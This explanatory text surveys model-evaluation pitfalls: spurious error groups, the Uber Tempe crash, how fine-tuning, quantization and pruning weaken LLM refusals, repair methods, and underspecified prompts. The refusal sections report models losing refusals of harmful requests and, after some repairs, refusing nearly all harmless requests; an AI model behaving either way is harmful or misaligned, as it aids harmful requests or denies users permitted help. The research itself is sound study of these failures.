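Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs in all weather, including snow. If the data include 200 snowy photographs, about 60 of them are errors. A tool that looks for similar images with many errors may show a developer 20 of those 60. The model does no worse in snow than in other weather, but a developer who sees only missed signs in snow may conclude that it does, and the company might then spend money on winter photographs it does not need.

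*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested how often people draw such wrong conclusions. The researchers trained a model to recognise everyday objects and showed 15 computer science students groups of images from Domino, from a rival tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. Each student described 12 groups, which produced 180 hypotheses about where the model does badly. The researchers searched for other images that fitted each description and found enough to check 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

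| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over the random errors was statistically significant. Hypotheses about groups that were easy to describe were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the two tools. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups. The study is small, and a radiologist or test driver might do better than students, but even an expert can't tell from a page of similar errors how many similar images the model got right.

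Chance also produces spurious groups. If a developer tests 40 independent properties, none connected with the errors, each at the usual 5% significance level, the probability that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a procedure called JANUS to guard against this. JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between questions with and without it. It then shuffles the yes-or-no labels at random to create decoys, which show how large a difference can arise by chance.

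With L real properties and K decoys, JANUS estimates the share of false findings above a threshold τ as

(L/K) · D(τ) / R(τ)

where D(τ) and R(τ) are the numbers of decoys and real properties whose differences reach τ. For example, if 5 of 100 decoys pass, about two of 41 real properties should pass by luck. If four real ones do pass, half of them are probably false, and the threshold is too low. JANUS requires an estimate of at most 10%, then checks the surviving properties on separate questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least ten points.

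The researchers tried JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic. In a task they built, the model had to find a code by looking through linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed this pattern. On two public benchmarks, another tool found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties the researchers chose to test.

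That does not show that the model is free of hidden failures on those benchmarks. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point difference in fewer than 4% of simulations, and only differences of about 36 to 47 points were confirmed in 80% of simulations. JANUS also did no better than older statistical methods. In simulations with no real pattern, it confirmed at least one false pattern in up to 8.5% of runs, compared with at most 1.6% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. Separate confirmation data and a much larger sample are useful to developers whichever test they prefer.

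### What recent evaluations add

Real data have no labels for unknown groups, so the tools for finding them are hard to judge. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) began with an artificial case. They added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made both correlate with disease in the training data. A tester who knew only about the lines would have missed the much larger performance gap caused by the tag. The simplified version of Domino found groups that reflected the tag's effect without any information about either mark.

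They then applied the method to real data without added marks. On 22,281 chest X-rays, a model for detecting enlarged hearts was right about 90% of the time in most of the 15 groups that the method formed, but less than 60% of the time in some. Separating patients by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses, did not reveal any group with accuracy that low. The discovered groups also matched these attributes poorly, so a developer would learn that the model has a problem but could not yet describe the affected patients in a requirement.

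On skin lesions, the method found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant cases in which accuracy was only 5%. The model must have classified roughly 680 or more of the benign lesions as malignant. This result may partly reflect how the method forms groups, since it gave the model's predictions a high weight (γ = 50). Malignant lesions are rare, so any group made up mainly of lesions the model classified as malignant would have low accuracy. However, the discovered groups did correspond well to visible features such as the lesion's size and colour. Even if the groups differ only by chance, the gap between the best and worst of 15 groups also tends to be larger than the gap between men and women.

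Researchers also disagree about what counts as finding a group. A common measure, which *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses, is how many of the ten images that best fit a discovered group belong to the known group. A tool can score ten out of ten and still miss most of the known group, so *CB-SLICE* also measures how much of that group the tool recovers.

Most of this work is about classifying whole images. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises existing benchmarks for relying mainly on simplified correlations and for lacking the labels needed to judge tools for object detection. In object detection, an image may contain several pedestrians and the model may miss only one. *CASPER* (2026), on testing products built on language models, lists similar limits. One recent method works only for classification and only with encoder-only models, which read text but do not write it. The evidence is therefore thinnest for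 driving systems and models that generate text, two of the uses that need it most.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence of events.

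| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
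| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, when the car was still about 107 metres away. The problem was in the rules for predicting where she would go. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system assigned each object a goal based on its class. It gave a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and gave an unknown object no goal. It then combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. But whenever the classification changed, the system discarded those positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

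Even a correct classification would not have fully solved the problem, because the system did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Unstable classification is a known weakness of such models. Giunchiglia and colleagues show a detector that correctly labelled a traffic light as red and, one frame later, labelled it as both red and green. Average accuracy over single frames does not measure whether labels stay consistent between frames.

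The car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) when the system recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so stopping would have taken at least 27 metres, and only about 22 remained. The design suppressed emergency braking for one second, to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, and did not allow full braking when it could only soften a collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic braking during testing because the Volvo radar might have interfered with Uber's. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures on that trip.

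Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met them, and their training covered the hazard, but the expectation that the car would avoid them was not built into the software's design. The test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, but that figure doesn't show how the software would have handled a crossing pedestrian on its own, since an attentive operator could take over before a mistake had consequences.

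The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the crash. The contributing factors they named were Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators, its failure to guard against their loss of attention, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars.

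Uber later changed the software so it could predict jaywalking and keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The company also allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a collision and kept Volvo's braking system active. According to Fortune, Uber claimed that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

Crashes of production cars have shown a similar weakness in relying on human supervision. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were among the causes of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Both involved partially automated cars that a driver must monitor constantly. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. Research in aviation and other industries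 suggests that a good record makes the problem worse, because people are less likely to notice a failure when the system rarely fails.

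## How fine-tuning and compression change refusal behaviour

Many organisations start from a language model that another company has already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tune it on their own data, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, and deploy it. The original developer may report the model's refusal rate in a system card, but the modified model has different parameters, so its refusal rate is only assumed to be the same until somebody repeats the tests. The same is true when a provider updates the model behind an online service, though the customer may not know it has changed.

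Fine-tuning usually adjusts the parameters θ to minimise a loss of this form:

L(θ) = −E[log π(y | x; θ)], with (x, y) drawn from the fine-tuning data

Here π(y | x; θ) is the probability the model assigns to the example answer y given the request x, so the loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the example answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) considers datasets that contain no harmful content and no examples of refusals. With such data, L does not measure how the model responds to harmful requests, so this is another case of pipeline underspecification, with an existing model as the starting point. The data may also favour compliance, since every example shows an assistant doing what it was asked.

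### Fine-tuning on harmless data

The best-known early evidence comes from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo, from OpenAI, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, from Meta, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. To test the models, they collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories based on the two companies' usage policies, and used GPT-4 to score every answer for harm from 1 to 5.

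Fine-tuning for one pass through the Alpaca dataset raised the number of answers with the worst score from 18 to 105 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 1 to 53 for Llama 2. With the Dolly dataset, the number rose from 15 to 79 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 2 to 40 for Llama 2. The starting numbers differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after fine-tuning. When they used another harmless dataset to turn Llama 2 into a model that also reads images, the number rose from 0 to 62.

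In both models, refusal seemed to weaken more for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories, so an average over all 330 requests understates the loss in those four. Larger training steps and smaller batches than the official guidelines recommend generally weakened refusal further, but longer training did not necessarily do so. All of these runs used data that a customer might reasonably consider safe, and a filter for harmful examples would have found little to remove.

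Newer and larger models have the same weakness. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment with three models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and tests them on the requests Qi and colleagues collected. After fine-tuning, the models' average harmfulness scores rose substantially, to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest model did no better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

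Training on mathematics can have a similar effect, even though mathematics has little to do with harmful requests. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. LoRA is a common method that saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. Afterwards, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters refused 61% to 66% of the harmful requests in three test collections, and Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, refused 54% to 61%. When fine-tuned on medical exam questions or general instructions instead, the Llama model refused 60% to 67%.

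These tables do not include the untuned models, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Elsewhere, Asif and Amiri report that the untuned Llama model complies with 7% of harmful requests, which would put the fall at roughly 30 points, but they do not name the test collection used for that figure. They also give no margins of error. The choice of random seed may have affected the results, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' experiments.

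### Models for medicine, law and finance

Specialist models provide a more practical test because people already use them. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, tests two medical models and the general models they are based on. The general model with 8 billion parameters had a safety score of 5.60, and its medical version scored 4.50. The drop was larger for the pair with 32 billion parameters, from 6.40 to 4.85.

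*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also compares medical models with their general counterparts. Safety fell in the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models, improved consistently in UltraMedical, and depended on model size in MedGemma. Medical fine-tuning can evidently preserve or even strengthen refusals, but a buyer cannot tell from a model's medical scores whether it has done so.

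Measured refusal rates also depend on which harmful requests are tested. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested published versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 2 that other developers had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The three Llama versions complied with none of 100 general harmful requests. When the harmful requests concerned the model's own field, the medical version complied with 29%, the law version with 17% and the finance version with 8%. The finance version of Gemma 2 complied with 21% of the general requests and 72% of the financial ones.

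A team that ran only the general test would have passed all three Llama versions. The researchers don't report how the original Llama 2 and Gemma 2 handled these specialist requests, so some of the weakness may have existed before the fine-tuning. This makes little difference to a hospital or bank, because the model it deploys would fail either way.

### Quantization and quality scores

Developers usually store each parameter of a language model as a 16-bit number. Quantization stores it with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and often faster. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a parameter of 0.234 becomes 0.2. Each error is small, but together they shift the probability of every word the model might write. If a model was only slightly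 more likely to begin with a refusal than with an answer, a small shift can make it answer instead.

Teams that compress a model often check first whether its ordinary answers are still good, and may skip or shorten the safety tests if they are. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined this shortcut on 51 combinations of model and storage format, of which six are baselines and 45 are compressed versions. The six models come from four families. They appear in up to seven levels of GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and in most cases also in AWQ and GPTQ, two common 4-bit formats.

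Each combination answered 735 prompts that tested quality and 468 that tested safety. Quality measures included BERTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how similar in meaning an answer is to a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusal, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

Kadadekar calls a compressed version a hidden-danger case if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline while its refusal rate for harmful requests is at least 10 points lower:

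ΔQ ≥ −2 and ΔR ≤ −10

The AWQ version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model easily meets the first condition, because its BERTScore rose by 8.27 points. It also meets the second, because its refusal rate fell by 61.82 points. Because a refusal rate cannot start above 100%, this version refuses at most 38.18% of the harmful requests. A team that looked only at BERTScore would prefer this version to the original.

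The gain in quality is odd, since rounding only removes information. Perhaps the compressed model's answers changed in length or style in a way that raised their BERTScore without making them better. If so, the score was a doubtful measure of quality here, which is another reason not to base a safety decision on it.

There were nine hidden-danger cases in all, spread very unevenly over the formats.

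| Format | Compressed versions | Hidden-danger cases |
|---|---|---|
| GGUF, about 4 to 8 bits | 22 | 0 |
| GGUF, about 3 bits | 6 | 1 |
| GGUF, about 2 bits | 6 | 1 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 |

A tenth version, also at about 2 bits, narrowly failed to meet the definition because its quality fell by 2.12 points. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were hidden-danger cases, but none of the GGUF versions at about 4 bits were, so the number of bits alone does not explain the loss. Kadadekar ran the GGUF versions in different software from the others, which may explain part of the difference.

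Quality and safety had no consistent relation across the six models. Kadadekar paired quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and calculated the correlation within each model. In every pairing, some models had a positive correlation and others a negative one. One would expect these mixed signs if quality carried no information about safety, because six random signs would all agree only about 3% of the time. The result is therefore evidence against using quality to predict safety. It does not prove that the relation differs between models, because each correlation comes from only a handful of versions.

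### A screen based on how refusals begin

Models that refuse reliably tend to begin with the same stock phrase. In Kadadekar's data, versions that had lost refusals began the remaining ones in more varied ways and wrote longer ones. He built a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), from this pattern. It uses four features of a model's refusals: the share that begin with the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the openings are spread, and the average length. The score is a weighted sum:

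RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Each φ is the size of the change in one feature after compression, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. The weights w reflect how closely each feature tracked the loss of refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model in GPTQ format, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points, scored 0.43. Of the 45 compressed versions, 23 scored as low risk. The other 22, which included all nine hidden-danger cases and the near miss, went on to direct safety tests.

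The score depends on the study it came from. If the relative number of different openings rises by 0.2, φ is 0.5 in a study where the changes run from 0 to 0.4, but 0.25 in one where they run from 0 to 0.8. Kadadekar also derived the weights and the threshold from the same 45 versions. He repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one version each time, and got the same result, but he kept the same features and threshold each time. He therefore tells other teams to recalibrate the score on their own models, particularly if they use another judge, larger models, longer conversations or languages other than English.

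Even a well-calibrated screen would save little, because a team can calculate the score only after running the compressed model on harmful requests and collecting its refusals. Kadadekar needed about 35 hours of processor time to generate all the safety answers and 15 to judge them, or roughly one hour per version. For models this small, the direct test takes so little processor time that there is hardly a reason to skip it. The screen also flagged every AWQ and GPTQ version, so it would not have eliminated any tests in those formats.

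The study has one author, an independent researcher, and the largest models tested have about 7 billion parameters. Language models judged the answers. The main judge, Gemma 3, agreed with the second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, on 89.9% of 11,470 answers, and the second judge's labels did not change the classification of any of the ten cases. However, the two judges may make the same mistakes, and nobody checked their labels by hand.

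The smaller cases also depend on how refusals are counted. One of the nine is the small Llama model at about 3 bits, with a fall of 13.64 points, but by the main judge's labels no model in that format changed by more than 8.18 points. The largest changes in AWQ and GPTQ are above 50 points by either count, so the evidence for those large falls is much stronger than for the falls of about 12 points.

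### Pruning and healing

Depth pruning shrinks a model by deleting whole blocks, the successive layers of computation that process each word. Developers then usually "heal" the model with a short round of fine-tuning. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the blocks from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They tested refusal on 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. Many of the harmless prompts in that collection, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, resemble unsafe ones.

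The four models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards. Scores in mathematics and function calling (requesting a software tool in the correct format) fell even further, with all four models losing at least 93% in each. A model in that state would fail any quality test, so a freshly pruned model is not a hidden danger in Kadadekar's sense. It can become one during healing, if the training restores the abilities that people test but not refusals.

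Dhoka and colleagues healed the pruned models by training them on several kinds of examples, including safety examples, with answers written by the unpruned model. When the data contained equal shares of each kind, the healed models largely recovered the original model's refusal behaviour, along with its faults. They also tried a planner that used short trial runs to set the amount of each kind. For the Qwen model, the planner included no safety data, and the healed model refused only 50% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 97% for the original.

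### Reading two refusal rates together

The planner's choice looks reckless, but by the study's combined safety score it did almost no harm. That score is the average of the share of unsafe prompts that the model refuses and the share of harmless prompts that it answers:

B = (R_unsafe + 1 − R_harmless) / 2

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
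| Qwen, original | 97% | 51% | 73% |
| Qwen, healed without safety examples | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| SmolLM2, healed with equal shares | 75% | 21% | 77% |
| SmolLM2, healed with a planned mix | 43% | 8% | 67.5% |

The two Qwen models have almost the same combined score, although the original refuses half of the harmless prompts and the healed one answers half of the unsafe ones. A model scores 50% whether it refuses every prompt or none. Because the planner considered safety only through this combined score, it had little to gain from safety examples.

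Either rate alone can mislead a developer. A team that tested only harmless prompts would conclude that healing had fixed Qwen's excessive caution, while one that tested only unsafe prompts would rate the original model nearly perfect. The phrase-matching program used to count refusals agreed with one researcher's labels on 92% of 240 answers and slightly undercounted refusals, but this error is too small to explain a gap of 47 points.

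Safety training can cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. Developers teach refusal with examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to associate some of the wording in these examples with refusing, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) calls such wording refusal triggers. Some of it is harmless. If many of the harmful requests begin with "Give me step-by-step instructions", the model may come to refuse a request for step-by-step instructions on baking bread. Training on more pairs of harmful requests and refusals may restore refusals after fine-tuning, but it may also strengthen this association. The paper proposes accounting for the triggers during safety training. In its experiments, this balanced resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests better than earlier methods did.

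### Repairs and their costs

Several measurements suggest that much of a model's ability to recognise harmful requests survives fine-tuning and compression, so developers may be able to restore refusals without teaching it that ability again. Chhabra and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 2 and its medical version on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. The medical version still separated the two groups, but less clearly, and at the layer they examined the signal towards refusal was about a quarter weaker. Nearly all of the loss came from earlier layers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* likewise attributes the loss to disruption of the mechanism that routes requests to refusals, and argues that this explains why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them.

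Kadadekar found that quantizing a model barely changed the internal direction associated with refusal, even when the refusal rate fell sharply. The cosine similarity to the original direction was above 0.97 (1 means identical). Comparing these directions therefore cannot replace testing what the model does.

One repair works during fine-tuning. RefusalGuard, the method of Asif and Amiri, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

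L = L_task + λ · L_geom

The second term grows when training changes the model's internal activity along the directions associated with refusal, and λ sets its weight. After harmless fine-tuning, models trained this way refused 93% to 97% of harmful requests, compared with 54% to 67% for ordinary LoRA, but their accuracy on the new task was 1.7 to 3.7 percentage points lower. RefusalGuard also edits the model differently from LoRA, so the penalty may not account for the entire difference. Asif and Amiri did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, so a refusal rate of 97% is hard to interpret.

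Other repairs work on models that are already fine-tuned. Chhabra and colleagues propose SPECTRA, which needs no further training. It makes a small change to the tuned model's weights that pushes its internal activity towards the original model's refusal pattern. The push is strong when the activity resembles what harmful prompts produce and close to zero otherwise. Compliance with harmful financial requests fell from 72% to 7% for the finance version of Gemma 2, but only from 8.5% to 7.1% for the finance version of Llama 2.

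The researchers then gave 1,000 ordinary instructions to five fine-tuned models and measured how much SPECTRA and five earlier methods increased the share that the models refused.

| Repair | Average increase in false refusals (percentage points) | Range over five models |
|---|---|---|
| SPECTRA | 0.2 | −0.8 to 1.3 |
| ROSI | 7.5 | 5.7 to 9.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 15.0 | 11.2 to 19.1 |
| Steer2Edit | 20.1 | 17.4 to 22.5 |
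| CAST | 61.9 | 55.8 to 65.9 |
| ActAdd | 94.0 | 88.9 to 98.5 |

After the ActAdd repair, the models refused nearly everything, so they would have scored very well on a test that contained only harmful requests. SPECTRA produced far fewer false refusals, but the comparison did not measure how many harmful requests each method blocked, and the other methods may block more. The comparison also used ordinary instructions, which are an easy test. The harmless but alarmingly worded prompts in XSTest might have produced more false refusals.

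SPECTRA has other drawbacks. A developer needs the original model and must choose settings separately for each tuned version. The finance version of Gemma 2, whose safety improved the most, lost 5 points on a general reading test. Both model families date from 2023 and 2024, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on current models.

A developer can also prepare a model before anyone fine-tunes it. The repeat of the Dolly experiment included models that the researchers had already pruned for safety, deleting selected weights instead of whole blocks. After fine-tuning, these models were 88% less harmful than the ordinary ones at 8 billion parameters, 59% at 14 billion and 32% at 32 billion. The benefit may shrink as models grow, but the smallest model came from a different family, so the models differ in more than size. For quantized models, Kadadekar lists methods that try to preserve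 or restore refusals but tested none of them. He recommends that teams test quality and safety side by side for every compressed version, and that they never skip the safety tests because a version's quality is good.

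## Requirements left out of prompts

A company can build a product on a language model without changing the model's parameters. The company's developers write a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and their software sends it to the model along with each customer's message. *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats such prompts as programs because the same text has to handle whatever customers type. Someone chatting with a model can rephrase a question until the answer is good enough, but a developer has to write instructions for requests that nobody has made yet.

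Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, use a travel adviser as their main example. Its prompt, which they found online, requires personalised recommendations in a friendly and enthusiastic tone. The adviser should also ask about unclear preferences and not handle bookings. The prompt omits visas, bad weather and dangerous activities. A customer who asks for a week in China in July may therefore receive an attractive itinerary that leaves out the entry requirements, and not learn about them until they reach the airport.

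A prompt is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter, so that several inconsistent behaviours satisfy it. For example, if a prompt for a travel itinerary doesn't mention visas, the response can include a visa reminder or leave it out and still satisfy the prompt. Unlike in pipeline underspecification, the model is fixed and the gap is in its instructions.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an omission is harder to notice than an ambiguity. Anyone who knows that Georgia is both a country and an American state can see that a request for a week in Georgia is ambiguous. But if the customer doesn't mention their nationality, nothing in the request looks wrong, and the model can assume a nationality and give confident visa advice.

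### How developers find missing instructions

Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software on prompts, at universities, start-ups and large technology companies. Most had their own prompt open during the interview. They typically wrote a basic description of the task, ran it, read the answers and added an instruction whenever something went wrong. One participant knew roughly 20% of the requirements at the start and learned the rest by observation. Another said that people "can read between the lines", while a model needs more specific instructions.

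Correcting a prompt could cause new faults. Eight participants had seen a prompt's performance get worse, often after they added requirements, and one said that earlier instructions would suddenly "deactivate". At another participant's company, a minor model version change broke almost everything, and the team had to rewrite many prompts. Liang and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own networks. They expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve.

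Finding omissions by looking at answers takes more examples than developers may expect. Suppose that a requirement is relevant to a share p_rel of requests, that the model violates it in a share p_viol of those, and that the developer notices a share p_not of the violations. One answer then reveals the omission with probability p = p_rel · p_viol · p_not, and N independent answers all fail to reveal it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the omission with probability s, a developer must therefore inspect

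N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − p)

answers. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a requirement is relevant to 20% of requests, the model violates it half the time, and the developer notices every violation. So p is 0.1, and a 95% chance of discovery takes 29 answers. One of Liang's participants described checking three or four examples by hand, and 50 to 100 after setting up a proper evaluation. Four examples would reveal this omission only 34% of the time, but 50 would almost certainly be enough.

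Bad advice about risky activities is harder to detect. If 5% of customers ask about something risky, such as a mountain hike, and the model gives dangerous advice to 2% of them, the probability p that a random example shows the problem is 0.001. A sample of 100 would then reveal it less than 10% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it would take about 3,000 examples.

Running the same request repeatedly often fails to reveal that a prompt is missing a requirement. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with details removed. Depending on the model and the version of the benchmark, all ten programs generated for a task behaved identically in 50% to 73% of tasks. In those tasks, the model used one interpretation every time, so comparing the programs gave no sign that the description was incomplete. Developers also cannot rely on the model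 to ask about missing details. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested agents that search for information and write reports. When a query lacked information, the agents most often answered without noticing the gap. When they did notice it, they usually made an assumption instead of asking.

### Sixty requirements for three products

To measure how models handle unstated requirements, Yang and colleagues compiled a final list of 60 requirements that a developer might plausibly have for three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. They drew 21 from existing prompts, including some from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 14 more by brainstorming possible failures, and the other 25 by examining answers from three smaller models and suggesting what was missing.

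The researchers removed near-duplicates and overly specific items, then asked three annotators per task to mark the requirements they considered important. They kept any requirement that at least one annotator marked. This left 20 requirements per task that someone might reasonably hold, though not everyone would agree on all of them. The list for travel advice includes visa rules, weather warnings and safety guidelines for people travelling alone.

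Each requirement also needed a validator, a program that serves as the test oracle. A language model drafted either a short script or a step-by-step checking plan for each requirement, and another model applied the plan to every answer. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6%. Judge models can be far too lenient. In an experiment in *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a judge accepted 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while an exact programmatic check accepted only 21.3%. Yang's validators have the easier task of checking one requirement at a time, and the human review suggests they make far fewer errors.

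The main experiment used 20 prompts per task, each stating 10 of the task's 20 requirements. The first prompt stated requirements 1 to 10, the second stated 2 to 11, and so on, returning to requirement 1 after requirement 20. Each requirement was therefore stated in ten prompts and left out of the other ten. The researchers ran the prompts on 100 test inputs per task with GPT-4o, the reasoning model o3-mini and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

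### What models do without being told

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers. How often they did so varied greatly with the kind of requirement.

| Requirements | Cases in which models met them almost always without being told |
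|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Relevant to every request | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| From existing prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From errors of smaller models | 21.5% |

Models often open with a summary whether or not the prompt asks for one, probably because their developers trained them to. A conditional requirement, which applies only to some requests, is harder to predict. An example is a visa reminder for trips abroad. Developers seem to choose the wrong requirements to specify. Only 3 of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional, and the models usually met the requirements from those prompts anyway.

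The 41.1% figure is an average over the researchers' own mix of sources. They collected 25 of the requirements by looking for things smaller models got wrong, so those were likely to be difficult for larger models too. A list taken entirely from existing prompts would have given about 65%. A developer therefore can't use the figure to predict what share of their own unstated requirements a model will meet.

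The scoring can also greatly understate the failure rate for conditional requirements, because the validators count a requirement as met whenever it does not apply. If only a fifth of customers plan to travel abroad, an adviser that never mentions visas still scores 80% on the visa requirement, even though it fails every customer who needs the reminder.

Whether a model met an unstated requirement also depended on the rest of the prompt. Yang and colleagues measured how much the score on each requirement varied between prompts. The standard deviation averaged 8.9 points for unstated requirements, more than twice the figure for stated ones. When they excluded requirements that conflicted with others, the average was above 7 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. Safety guidelines for solo travellers were among the least stable, so a developer who edited only the tone of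 the travel prompt could lose the safety advice.

The team repeated the work with health advice and lesson planning, using 20 new requirements for each, and found the same pattern. Models met stated requirements in 83.6% of answers and unstated ones in 59.5%. The results also held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model that is newer than the others but still from 2025.

Even a very capable model can fail because its prompt doesn't say what an answer must contain. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tests whether a model can tell when to act on a request, ask a question or relax one of the user's conditions. GPT-6 Astra often chose correctly but left out something the answer needed, such as a specific enough question. The automatic checker accepted 50.79% of its answers at first and 94.40% once the prompt spelled out the required content. This result comes from only one benchmark, which uses its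 own definition of a complete answer.

### When the provider updates the model

Behaviour that a developer relies on but does not state may disappear when the model changes. Yang and colleagues ran their prompts on three versions of GPT-4o from May, August and November 2024, and on three generations of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. After most updates, the score on a requirement stayed about the same or improved, but in 22.9% of cases it fell. The score fell by more than 20 points in 5.9% of cases where the requirement was unstated, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. In the health and lesson tasks, the rates were 4.3% and 2.3%.

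If a product's requirements resemble those in the study and its prompt omits ten that matter, each update would sharply reduce compliance with about 0.6 of them on average. Even the small update from the May to the August version of GPT-4o made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable product descriptions and 14% less likely to mention customer support. The researchers suggest that updates make models better at following instructions but also change their defaults, so only the stated requirements reliably benefit.

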